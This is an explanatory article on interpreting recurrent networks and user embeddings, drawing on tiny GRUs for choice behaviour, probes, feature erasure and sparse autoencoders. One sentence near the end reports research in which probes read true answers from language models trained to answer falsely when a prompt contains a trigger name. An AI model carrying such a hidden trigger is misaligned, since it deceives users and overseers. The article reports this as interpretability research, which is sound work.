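To make a prediction, a sentiment network multiplies its final state by one list of weights, so it is easy to see how moving along the line changes the score. In Facebook's model, the effect of that movement depends on the current context, so engineers would have to study each context separately.

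Even so, the search for modifiers could be useful for user logs, since nobody has to know the modifiers in advance. At Feedzai, for example, engineers could feed each type of event to the account takeover GRU and measure how much that event changes the effect of a later transfer. If a password change had a large effect that faded over a few days, they could give a simpler model a feature that multiplies the transfer amount by a decayed count of recent password changes.

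## Choice behaviour: recurrent networks with one to four units

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to search a large hidden state for the few directions that mattered. Researchers can avoid that search by using a network with so few units that they can plot its entire hidden state. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried this on the simple problem of predicting a subject's next choice from their past choices and rewards.

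Researchers usually model choice behaviour with a cognitive model, a short set of equations for how an animal or person learns. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead used GRUs with one to four units. The GRUs predicted choices better than the equations did, and plots of their hidden states suggested how to correct the equations.

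### Six choice tasks

In the simplest task, reversal learning, a monkey chooses between two options. One gives a reward on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, until the probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and the chance of a reward depends on the state. In a third task, the state each option usually leads to also changes. People did more complex versions, with more options or a second choice after the first, but each person completed far fewer trials than the animals did.

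| Task | Subjects | Trials | Best network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 2 units |
| Two-stage with changing transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 units |
| Reversal learning, three options | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5 to 20 units |
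| Two-stage with a second choice | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5 to 20 units |

Two more mouse datasets bring the total to eight. Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network for each subject. Each network takes the last choice, the state that followed and the reward as inputs, and outputs the probability of each option on the next trial.

A GRU with one or two units has about 40 to 80 weights, while a cognitive model has 2 to 10 parameters, so the GRU could fit the training data better without predicting new trials better. For the animals, Ji-An and colleagues therefore divided each subject's trials into ten parts and tested the models on each part in turn, using the other nine for training and choosing settings. The GRUs outperformed all the cognitive models, more than 30 across the tasks, although some of the gains were modest. For people, networks with two to four units outperformed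 every cognitive model that stores the same number of values.

The GRUs needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject, more than the cognitive models. Distillation, which Che and colleagues used on hospital records, reduced this requirement. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 20-unit network on all subjects, then trained a tiny network to match its probabilities for one subject. For a representative mouse, the tiny network needed 350 trials to outperform the best cognitive model, compared with 3,000 without distillation.

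### A learning rule as a straight line

With two options, a single number, the logit L, can describe the subject's current preference. L is the logarithm of the odds of choosing option 1. At L = 0 the subject is indifferent, and at L = 2 it chooses option 1 with a probability of 88%. In a one-unit network, the hidden state determines L, so a plot of how L changes shows everything the network does. Ji-An and colleagues plot the change in L after the next trial against the current L, with a separate curve for each kind of trial, such as "chose option 1, got a reward".

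A standard learning rule moves the preference a fixed fraction α of the way towards a target L*:

change in L = α(L* − L)

On the plot, this is a straight line with slope −α that crosses zero at L*, where the trial no longer changes the preference. Suppose α is 0.3, and the target is 2 after a reward for option 1, −2 after a reward for option 2 and 0 after no reward. A subject that prefers option 2, with L = −1, chooses option 1 with a probability of 27%. One trial then has these effects:

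| Trial | Calculation | New L | Probability of option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for option 1 | 0.3 × (2 + 1) = +0.9 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Reward for option 2 | 0.3 × (−2 + 1) = −0.3 | −1.3 | 21% |
| No reward | 0.3 × (0 + 1) = +0.3 | −0.7 | 33% |

The unexpected reward has three times the effect of the expected one. The rule is also a decayed count like those in the first section, because on each trial it multiplies the old L by 0.7 and then adds 0.6, −0.6 or 0.

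A subject might instead reason about which option is currently better. If it is 50% sure that option 1 is better, a reward for option 1 in the monkeys' task raises this to 70%. If it is only 5% sure, the same reward raises it to 11%, since a lucky reward is more plausible than a swap. Both figures ignore the small chance of a swap between trials. The unexpected reward now has the smaller effect, so the curve bends towards zero at the extremes. A missing reward for option 2 changes the subject's belief in exactly the same way as a reward for option 1, so those two curves coincide.

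### What the curves revealed

The plot for one monkey looked more like the simple learning rule than like this kind of reasoning. Unexpected rewards had large effects, and unrewarded trials moved the preference towards indifference. But the lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. The rate at any point is the change in L divided by L* − L. If a reward adds 0.9 at L = −1 but only 0.1 at L = 1, and L* is 2, the rate falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

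When the monkey strongly preferred one option, the two curves for unrewarded trials also separated, so its next choice after an unrewarded trial depended on which option it had just tried. Rewards for one option also produced a stronger lasting preference than rewards for the other. None of the cognitive models included these effects.

In the two-stage task, a reward that followed a rare transition unexpectedly moved some rats towards indifference between the two options. The effect was weaker in the task with changing transitions, but animals that showed it more strongly tended to perform better (correlation 0.62).

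Networks with two units revealed a rule that Ji-An and colleagues could write as an equation. They connected each unit to only one option, so that each unit acted as that option's value. In the usual learning rule, the value of an unrewarded choice shrinks towards zero. In the GRU, it drifted towards the value of the other option:

new value = old value + α × (value of the other option − old value)

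Suppose a monkey chooses an option with a value of 0.2 over one with a value of 0.6 and gets no reward. With α = 0.25, the usual rule lowers the chosen option's value to 0.15, but the revised rule raises it to 0.30. After many failures in a row, the usual rule leaves the monkey preferring the other option, whereas the revised rule leaves it indifferent between the two.

Ji-An and colleagues applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for short equations that reproduce given data, to the two-unit network, and this led to the same rule. They then fitted the revised model to the monkey's actual choices, which it predicted better than models with conventional forgetting did and nearly as well as the two-unit GRU. Wang and colleagues proposed this step for prefetching.

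The networks fitted to human choices had too many units to plot in this way, so Ji-An and colleagues fitted a linear equation to the changes in each stored preference. In the task with drifting rewards, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the values of the others. The revised equation compares each reward with a reference level and updates the chosen and unchosen options at different rates, and it predicted choices better than the classical models.

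### A penalty for stored information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, let training decide how many values to store. Their network starts with five, each with its own small update network. Every stored value passes through a noisy channel between one trial and the next, as does every input to an update. Training minimises

prediction error + β × information cost

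The penalty depends on how precisely a channel transmits its value. A channel that outputs only standard noise has no penalty. If it transmits a value of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25, the penalty is about 0.8, and reducing the variance to 0.01 raises it to 2.3. The network therefore learns to keep a value precise only if that improves its predictions enough. After training, researchers can see which channels are open, and therefore which inputs affect each stored value.

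To test the method, Miller and colleagues simulated choices from three known models:

| Simulated model | What it stores | What the network recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the value of each of two options | two values, each changing only after its own option |
| Actor-critic | the average recent reward, and a preference between options | one value that depends only on reward, and one that depends on choice, reward and the first value |
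| Bounded accumulator | the difference between two counts of pulses | one value that follows the difference |

The result depended on β, which set the strength of the penalty. If the penalty was too strong, the network stored too little and predicted worse, and if it was too weak, the network was more complicated than the true model. In all three cases, Miller and colleagues could identify the right structure by choosing the simplest network that still predicted well. But their data were very clean, with 500,000 simulated choices for each of the first two models.

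They then applied the method to 20 rats choosing between two options whose reward rates drifted. The best existing model of these rats, built by hand, has three components: fast reward-seeking, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". With β = 0.003, the new networks predicted about as well as this model. With β = 0.001, they did slightly better and matched LSTMs whose size had been tuned.

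For one rat, the strongest penalty (β = 0.03) left a single value that mixed reward-seeking with repetition. Lowering β to 0.01 added a separate, slower value for repetition, and lowering it to 0.003 added a third, very slow value that changed how the other two updated. Miller and colleagues report that the rats' networks typically stored few values, but their examples go no lower than 0.003, so it is less clear how easy the most accurate networks are to interpret.

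### Two units can still be entangled

Miller and colleagues also trained ordinary GRUs of different sizes on the same rats. They measured the average probability (a geometric mean) that each network assigned to the rats' actual choices. Going from one unit to two raised this average by 2.16 percentage points, and going from two to 13 added another 0.53. The second unit accounted for 80% of the total gain, but they considered the rest meaningful.

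Ji-An and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gain beyond two to four units in their animal data. This may be partly because they cut sessions into blocks of about 150 trials, which probably made it hard for a network to learn anything that changes over several hundred trials, like the very slow value in Miller's rat. They acknowledge that they could have missed slow variables or lacked the data to detect them.

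Even a small state can be hard to interpret. On the simulated actor-critic data, each unit of a two-unit GRU depended on the other unit and on both inputs, so neither matched a stored value of the true model. The same problem arises when two units store the sum and difference of two decayed counts. Connecting each unit to one option, as Ji-An and colleagues did, makes such mixing less likely. With one unit, plotting L avoids the problem, because L is computed from the predicted probability and doesn't depend on the unit's scale or sign.

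### From networks to programs

Researchers have since applied information penalties to harder problems. Liu (2024) used Miller's design to study monkeys playing matching pennies, a game where each player tries to predict the other's choice. The networks combined long-term habits, such as repeating choices, with short-term strategies against the opponent, and fitted the data better than classic models. Jain (2025) trained one network to predict both mice's choices and dopamine signals from the same stored values. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the design to people learning a task with hidden structure.

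*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) describes a model designed to be partly readable. A linear model with named inputs predicts each choice, and a neural network learns only how the linear model's weights change from trial to trial. An analyst can then read the current weights, even if it is unclear why they last changed.

Other researchers search for readable models directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write and improve short programs that predict choices. The programs outperformed the best cognitive models for all three species studied. According to a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), there was a trade-off between accuracy and readability among the programs, and the team chose its final ones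 mostly for accuracy. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a 2026 preprint, presents a similar search as a way to spare people the work of interpreting flexible models.

Such searches can produce different models for the same task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the models that two search methods found for one learning task. Both methods added forgetting, but in one model only the values of unchosen options fade, while in the other all values do. Both models are easy to read, but it would take further experiments to show which describes the subjects better.

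### Would a small state work for user logs?

None of these studies predicts app visits or fraud, so what follows is inference. Facebook's GRU stores 128 numbers per user, and Feedzai's stores at least 64 per card. Four may be too few for these models, partly because they handle many more kinds of event. Reversal learning with two options has only four kinds of trial, so the plot for a one-unit network has four curves. If Facebook's app had ten tabs, the badge count, active tab, time gap and access flag alone would allow 100 × 10 × 50 × 2 = 100,000 kinds of session. Nobody could inspect that many curves, though engineers could group similar sessions.

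Ji-An and colleagues also trained a separate network for each subject, whereas Facebook used the same weights for everyone. With separate networks, the weights can store a subject's lasting habits and the hidden state can track recent events. With shared weights, the hidden state must also record what kind of user someone is. Training a network for each user would require far more data per user than Facebook's sample contained, which was about 60 sessions on average. The public phone data would be more suitable because their logs are much longer.

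A smaller state might also lose the accuracy that justified using a GRU. On MobileTab, the GRU's lead over the trees was only 0.018 in PR-AUC, so a slight loss would matter. The loss can vary a lot between tasks. In Wu and colleagues' hospital study, a five-unit GRU matched a 100-unit one at predicting ventilation but did much worse at predicting deaths among patients with HIV.

A company could fairly easily test how many units its model needs by training GRUs with sizes doubling from 2 to 128 units and comparing their accuracy. If eight units kept most of the lead over hand-built features, engineers would have much less to interpret. They could also give a small GRU's prediction function the aggregation features as extra inputs, so that the GRU's state would need to store only what those features miss. An information penalty could then show which inputs each stored value depends on. For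 example, a value that depended only on access flags and time gaps would be a good candidate for a new decayed count.

Engineers could draw Ji-An's plot for a large network without retraining it. Ji-An and colleagues did this for a 48-unit LSTM that had learned to earn rewards in the two-stage task. Its plot resembled that of a model that reasons about which state is better, but had several parallel lines where that model had one. The same preference could therefore change by different amounts, depending on earlier trials.

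For the prefetching GRU, engineers could fix the context and the time gap, and plot how the predicted logit changes after a session in which the user visits the tab. If the points formed a thin curve, they could try replacing that part of the model with a simple update rule. A wide band would mean that something else in the hidden state affects the update, and comparing users at the top and bottom of the band might show what it is.

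## User embeddings: probes and sparse autoencoders

Plotting how a predicted logit changes can help explain a model that makes one kind of prediction. Recommendation and advertising systems often summarise each user in a single learned vector, the user embedding, and use it for many predictions, so there is no single logit to plot. Researchers therefore examine the vector, using probes to test whether it contains quantities that people can already name and sparse autoencoders to search for patterns that nobody has listed.

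### From counters to sequence encoders

By 2018, YouTube was using a recurrent network to recommend videos. *Latent Cross*, the paper that describes it, found that feed-forward recommenders are inefficient at learning how context features combine. Wang and colleagues borrowed this network's context adjustment for Facebook's prefetching model.

*Towards Neural Mixture Recommender for Long Range Dependent User Sequences* (2019) points out that recurrent networks have trouble with patterns that span long histories. Many services have since moved to encoders that use attention. These encoders store a list of the user's past events instead of a running state. They compute a vector for each event and adjust it according to the others, using learned weights for how much each one counts. They then often average the adjusted vectors into one user embedding, a step called pooling.

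Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) explains why the company rebuilt its advertising system around event sequences. Engineers are unlikely to think of every useful interaction in so much data. They also tend to create many versions of the same feature with different aggregation rules, and these overlapping versions take up storage and computing power. Facebook's prefetching team had the same problem with its thousands of database keys per user.

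A year later, Meta (2025) described GEM, a large advertising model that transfers what it learns to the company's other advertising models. *COFFEE* (2026) presents another sequence-based ad-ranking system, which combines time-stamped records of activities such as views and likes. In a research project, Meta (2026) is learning embeddings for users, advertisers and products together. However, some designs use one model for the event sequence and another for the remaining features. Meta notes that these designs still depend on manual feature engineering and lose information between the two models.

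The opaque part of such a system is now often a pooled embedding instead of a recurrent state. Because the encoder keeps the events, engineers can delete one and recompute the embedding. After retraining, they can also recompute every user's embedding from the stored events, whereas Facebook would have to translate its old hidden states or build up new ones. But the embedding is no easier to read than a recurrent state, since its coordinates need not have any fixed meaning. And when several models use the same embedding, a pattern that matters to one may be irrelevant to the others.

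### Probing for known features, then erasing them

An engineer can check whether a user embedding contains the number of logins in the last 7 days by training a linear probe to predict that number from the embedding and testing it on new users. They should also train a probe on shuffled data, in which each user's embedding is paired with another user's login count. If the probe trained on real data does no better than the one trained on shuffled data, it provides no evidence that the embedding contains the login count.

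Even a successful probe doesn't show that any prediction depends on the login count. To test this, the engineer can erase the count from the embedding and see whether the predictions get worse.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies both tests to networks that read electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Clinicians have built features from these recordings for decades, such as the strength of the signal in different frequency bands. The newer networks learn from the raw signal and often predict better. The study covers three networks, five clinical tasks and 63 hand-built features, or 945 combinations, and proceeds in three steps:

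1. Probe: predict each feature from the network's activations at every layer, and compare the result with probes for shuffled values and random noise.
2. Erase: at the layer where the feature is easiest to read, remove the directions that vary with it. Then run the rest of the network and measure the fall in accuracy.
3. Rebuild: train a logistic regression on the features that passed the second test, and see how close it comes to the network.

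Erasing a feature means subtracting the vector's component along that feature's direction. Suppose a vector of two numbers differs from the average by (2, 1), and the login count varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The component in that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves a difference of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the login direction. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vector. The EEG study also removed random directions for comparison, because deleting any part of a vector can do some damage.

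| Result for a feature in one network and task | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, and erasing it lowers accuracy | 648 | 68.6% |
| Readable, but no confirmed effect on accuracy | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not readable | 98 | 10.4% |

Almost a quarter of the readable features (199 of 847) had no confirmed effect. A network can preserve information that a given task doesn't require. For example, an embedding that can reconstruct a customer's purchases may contain the hour of each one, even if a model that predicts cancellations ignores it. Erasing a feature may also have an effect too small to detect, so some of the 199 could still matter slightly.

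Erasing can also make an unused feature look important. If customers who log in often also buy often, removing the login count also removes part of the purchase count, and the model may have used only the purchase count. In the EEG study, some groups of frequency features had correlations above 0.8. Keeping only one feature from each group hardly changed the average effect for the whole family, so near-duplicates hadn't inflated the family's effect, but the test doesn't show which feature in a group the network uses.

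### How much the confirmed features explain

In the third step, the confirmed features recovered 79.3% of the networks' advantage on average. This is a share of the gap closed, but the simple model in the comparison received only random numbers. That is a very low starting point. The study also reports scores for a logistic regression on the signal's energy in five standard frequency bands, which makes a more realistic baseline. The table shows how much the choice matters for one of the networks, CSBrain. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, except for sleep stages and seizure types, which use an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall):

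| Task | Random numbers | Band energies | Confirmed features | CSBrain | Share closed, from random | Share closed, from band energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.477 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 97% | 18% |
| Sleep stages | 0.191 | 0.661 | 0.741 | 0.792 | 92% | 61% |
| Seizure detection | 0.512 | 0.881 | 0.817 | 0.955 | 69% | −86% |
| Stress | 0.481 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.794 | 68% | 6% |
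| Seizure types | 0.268 | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.932 | 53% | −31% |

On both seizure tasks, the confirmed features did worse than band energies alone, perhaps because the logistic regression overfitted the larger set. Sleep staging was the only task where they closed much of the gap left by the simplest readable model. Engineers who run this test on a user embedding should start from the best counts they already have.

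An embedding can also lose a useful feature. Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026), in *From Packets to Patterns*, recorded encrypted network traffic from students' phones and trained a transformer to fill in missing hours. They then probed its 64-number vectors for ten standard measures of daily activity and could recover eight. For morning activity, one of the eight, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.75. They could not recover relative amplitude, the contrast between a person's most and least active hours, for which the correlation was 0.12.

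Yet relative amplitude was one of the most useful hand-built features. Students with higher relative amplitude tended to sleep better and report less stress. Mahmood and colleagues suggest two reasons why the probe failed. The first is that converting each person's activity to ranks removed absolute levels, but they computed the hand-built feature from the same ranks, so this can't be the full explanation. The second, that the transformer smooths out extreme hours, is more plausible.

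### Sparse autoencoders: searching for unknown features

A probe needs a target, so it can't find a pattern that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. For an embedding u, the standard version computes

- weights: w = ReLU(W₁u + b)
- reconstruction: û = W₂w

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W₂ is one learned direction. Training minimises

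‖û − u‖² + λ × (sum of the weights)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises large weights and pushes many to zero, and λ sets its strength. All directions have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, explain why this might work for user embeddings. They work at Amazon, and they assume that each customer is a mixture of a few behaviour types, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". Each purchase comes from one of these types. If the user embedding is the average of the customer's product vectors, then its expected value is

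u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where wₖ is the share of purchases that come from type k, and dₖ is the average vector of that type's products. Suppose dog products average (1, 0), garden products (0, 1) and baby products (0.6, 0.8). A customer with 70% dog purchases and 30% baby purchases has the embedding 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24).

This embedding has two numbers for three behaviour types, so different mixtures can produce the same vector. Weights of 0.88 for dogs and 0.24 for gardening would also match it, but they add up to 1.12 instead of 1, so the penalty favours the correct answer.

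Even if the derivation is correct, an autoencoder may not find the true customer types. For example, a customer who buys half dog products and half garden products has the embedding (0.5, 0.5). The autoencoder can reproduce this with weights of 0.625 for babies and 0.125 for dogs. These add up to 0.75, whereas the true weights add up to 1, so the penalty favours describing the customer mainly as a new parent. Such coincidences are less likely with more dimensions.

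The derivation is exact only for averages. Attention lets events influence one another, so for a transformer Kozaczuk and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. They also assume that a customer's purchases are independent, which leaves out the order of events. The argument doesn't directly cover a vector taken from the last position in a sequence, such as a GRU's hidden state, so it is an open question whether hidden states have the same structure.

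### Seventy-five known types of customer

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with known answers. They had a language model invent 75 behaviour types, gave each of 100,000 artificial customers between two and six of them, and had another language model write the customers' purchase histories. Between 5% and 20% of each customer's purchases were noise. They built some embeddings by averaging vectors of the product names, and others by training a transformer recommender on the histories and averaging its final layer.

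They then trained an autoencoder with 300 directions and compared it with older methods. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent directions. K-means groups similar customers and describes each one by their similarity to the group centres. A type counts as found if some learned direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the true one. The last column measures how well each method recovers individual customers' mixtures, where 1 would be perfect:

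| Method | Types found, averaged products | Types found, transformer | Match with customers' true mixtures, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 100% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Independent component analysis | 95% | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 79% | 52% | 0.45 |
| Linear model trained on the true mixtures | not applicable | not applicable | 0.78 |

The autoencoder found 73 of the 75 types in the transformer's embeddings, but it was much less accurate at estimating how strongly each type applied to each customer. It also tended to split one type across several directions. On averaged product vectors with 128 dimensions, the median correlation between a direction and its best-matching type was about 0.35. Merging similar directions raised it to about 0.70. In one comparison on these vectors, independent component analysis gave purer single features than the autoencoder.

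The test also suits the method. The artificial customers really are mixtures of a few types, and the researchers shuffled each history before training the transformer, so the order of purchases carried no information. Real customers often buy things in a meaningful order, such as a cot before a pushchair, and a recurrent network's advantage may come from learning such sequences.

### Automatic names for real customers

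Kozaczuk and colleagues used real data on 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers and a million film ratings by 6,040 people. A language model named each learned direction after comparing the histories of users who activated it with those of users who didn't. An analyst could then type a description such as "new parent", and another language model would pick the relevant directions. The system ranked customers by how strongly they activated those directions.

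The purchase data include a survey in which people reported recent life events. The table shows lift, which is how much more common the right people are at the top of the ranking than in the whole population:

| Method | Purchase categories, such as pet products | Life events (new parent, moved home) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.93 | 5.30 |
| Independent component analysis | 1.86 | 4.75 |
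| K-means | 1.85 | 4.29 |
| Matching text summaries of purchases | 1.39 | 2.13 |

The autoencoder did best, but the two older methods came close. On the film data, where the embeddings came from two transformers, the autoencoder and K-means had similar lift. The main difference was that the autoencoder's directions overlapped less. For people who watched the *Jurassic Park* films, the top five K-means features all described some kind of comedy, while the autoencoder's covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

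The purchase embeddings are a compressed table of purchase counts in 1,864 categories over six-month windows, so they are aggregation features. A company with the table can search for people who bought nappies without using an embedding. Sparse autoencoders would be more useful for embeddings that contain information the counts omit, and the film data are a better test of that.

Automatic naming also makes sensitive information easier to find. Someone with the embeddings and a few example histories could look for people who have recently had a child. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that a company can also use the names to find and remove sensitive directions. In credit scoring, a reviewer could look for directions that track religion or ethnicity, though the embedding could still contain a proxy even if no direction had such a name.

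### Changing what a recommender recommends

The retrieval tests show that the directions describe users, but not that a recommender relies on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on film and music histories without genre information, then trained autoencoders on the transformers' internal vectors. They tested whether the models relied on the resulting features by changing the features and observing the recommendations.

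The autoencoder feature most correlated with each film genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single coordinate of the original vectors. The autoencoder had an advantage because it had 2,048 features, while the vectors had only 64 coordinates. A probe trained on the genre labels reached 0.70. But some autoencoder features matched patterns that no genre label describes, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s.

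When Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the science-fiction feature to a very high value for one user, every recommended film was science fiction. Setting it below zero removed the genre from another user's list. Moderate changes usually reduced recommendation accuracy by less than 10%. The autoencoder's directions changed recommendations about as effectively as those found by probes, although results differed by genre. Changing a feature and observing the effect gives better evidence that the model uses it than a correlation does, for the same reason that erasing a feature is better evidence than probing for it.

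The representation wasn't very sparse, however. At the setting the researchers chose, about 102 features were active at a time, more than the 64 numbers in the original vector. A stronger penalty reduced this to 29 and lowered the recommender's accuracy score from 0.098 to 0.095. Someone trying to understand one recommendation would probably prefer 29 named features to 102, but 29 is still a lot to read.

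### Discovered features in a simple regression

Mahmood and colleagues used simple regressions to compare features from a sparse autoencoder with hand-built features as predictors of weekly survey scores for sleep disturbance, stress and loneliness. Each regression used one feature and estimated separately whether people with higher values had different scores from other people, and whether a person's score changed in weeks when their own value was higher than usual.

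The hand-built features had five statistically significant associations, all with differences between people and none with changes within the same person. The autoencoder produced 70 candidate features that were common to many students, and 12 of these had 14 associations that passed further checks. Some of these associations were with weekly changes within the same person, especially in loneliness. The researchers named the features after the time of day and the apps in use, such as "late-night phone inactivity" and "morning work videoconferencing".

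The evidence is thin because it comes from 25 students and 124 weekly surveys. To pass the checks, a feature only had to reduce prediction error by more than 0.5% compared with always predicting the average and get the direction right more than 60% of the time. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, but they wanted to describe associations and didn't test forecasts.

The labels also suggest a simpler explanation. The hand-built set included activity by time of day and the share of traffic from each type of app, but apparently no combination of the two. The label "morning work videoconferencing" describes such a combination. An engineer could count the hours of work-app traffic before noon and add that count to the regression. If the count worked as well as the learned feature, the autoencoder would have been useful for finding a good aggregation feature, and engineers could then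 use that feature without running the transformer again.

### Can a random dictionary do as well?

Researchers who study language models have become more sceptical of sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions were random and fixed. Kozaczuk and colleagues report that these could match fully trained ones when there were many more directions than dimensions in the vector. If random directions do as well, a plausible name for a learned direction is weak evidence that the network uses that concept.

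Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a version of this baseline on their artificial customers. It performed about as well as the trained autoencoder only when the embedding was very small, so that there were many more directions than dimensions (for example, 300 directions in 16 dimensions, a ratio of about 19). They left the baseline out of their experiments on real data, where the ratio was 4.

That reply doesn't work for the other two studies. Mahmood and colleagues used eight times as many directions as dimensions, and Klenitskiy and colleagues used 32 times as many, so random directions might do well there too. The steering results are somewhat reassuring, because changing the science-fiction feature changed the recommendations as expected. Still, both studies would be more convincing if their baselines included a random dictionary.

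Kozaczuk and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2026) as showing that autoencoders can fail to recover a language model's true features, and respond with the 73 types found in their own artificial data. That is a good result, but those data fit the method's assumptions. Nobody knows the true types of real customers, and the example of the dog-owning gardener shows how the penalty can produce the wrong ones.

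An autoencoder's features can also change with the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the same language model with a reference trained on 500 million vectors. For one design, only 2.2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million vectors, and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction error was already close to the reference's with much less data, so a low error doesn't show that the features are stable.

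Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found substantially different features in autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a milder interpretation, that the unstable features carry little information and the small groups of directions they belong to reappear across runs. The sum and difference of the two decayed counts in the first section are a similar case.

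User datasets can be far smaller than these. Mahmood and colleagues applied their autoencoder to only 30,848 vectors. The figures for language models may not apply to user embeddings, which are usually shorter and may contain fewer patterns. On the artificial customers, repeated training runs found between 97% and 100% of the types. Engineers who want to build a feature from a learned direction should still train several autoencoders and keep only the directions that reappear.

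### Naming single units

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that single coordinates correlate poorly with genres, which also suggests that individual units are hard to interpret.

However, some coordinates are easier to interpret individually than others. A neuron's value comes directly from a function applied to each unit separately, which can make single units meaningful. Klenitskiy and colleagues examined the output of a whole transformer block, which sums contributions from several parts of the network. A pooled embedding is usually an average of such outputs, so its single coordinates are unlikely to have meanings that can be labeled.

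A GRU's units pass through tanh and have their own gates, so in this respect they are more like neurons. It would be worth naming them one by one, with the automatic method Kozaczuk and colleagues used for learned directions, before training an autoencoder on a hidden state.

### Recurrent models and deployed features

Most of this evidence comes from transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested several methods on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent language models that carry a fixed-size state from word to word. Most of the methods worked. Linear probes could recover the correct answer to a question from models trained to give a wrong one whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Adding a vector to the recurrent state could also influence the output, and in one case it made a model write its story in French.

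In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba to compress its activations from 768 numbers to 230, not to find a large set of separate concepts. They then multiplied selected activations in Mamba and similar models by a constant, which improved performance by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks. In Mamba, they selected 668 of the 768 components, which doesn't narrow them down to a few that an engineer could study. Neither paper examines user histories or tests whether a sparse autoencoder can recover known behaviour types from a GRU.

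None of these studies reports that a company has put a discovered feature into a simpler model and deployed it. Kozaczuk and colleagues use their features to find and describe audiences, and Klenitskiy and colleagues use theirs to adjust the original recommender. Both uses still need the encoder. A simpler model would need a rule that works directly on the log. Such a rule is easy to write for a feature like Japanese animation, since it only has to count the Japanese animated films among the user's last 20.
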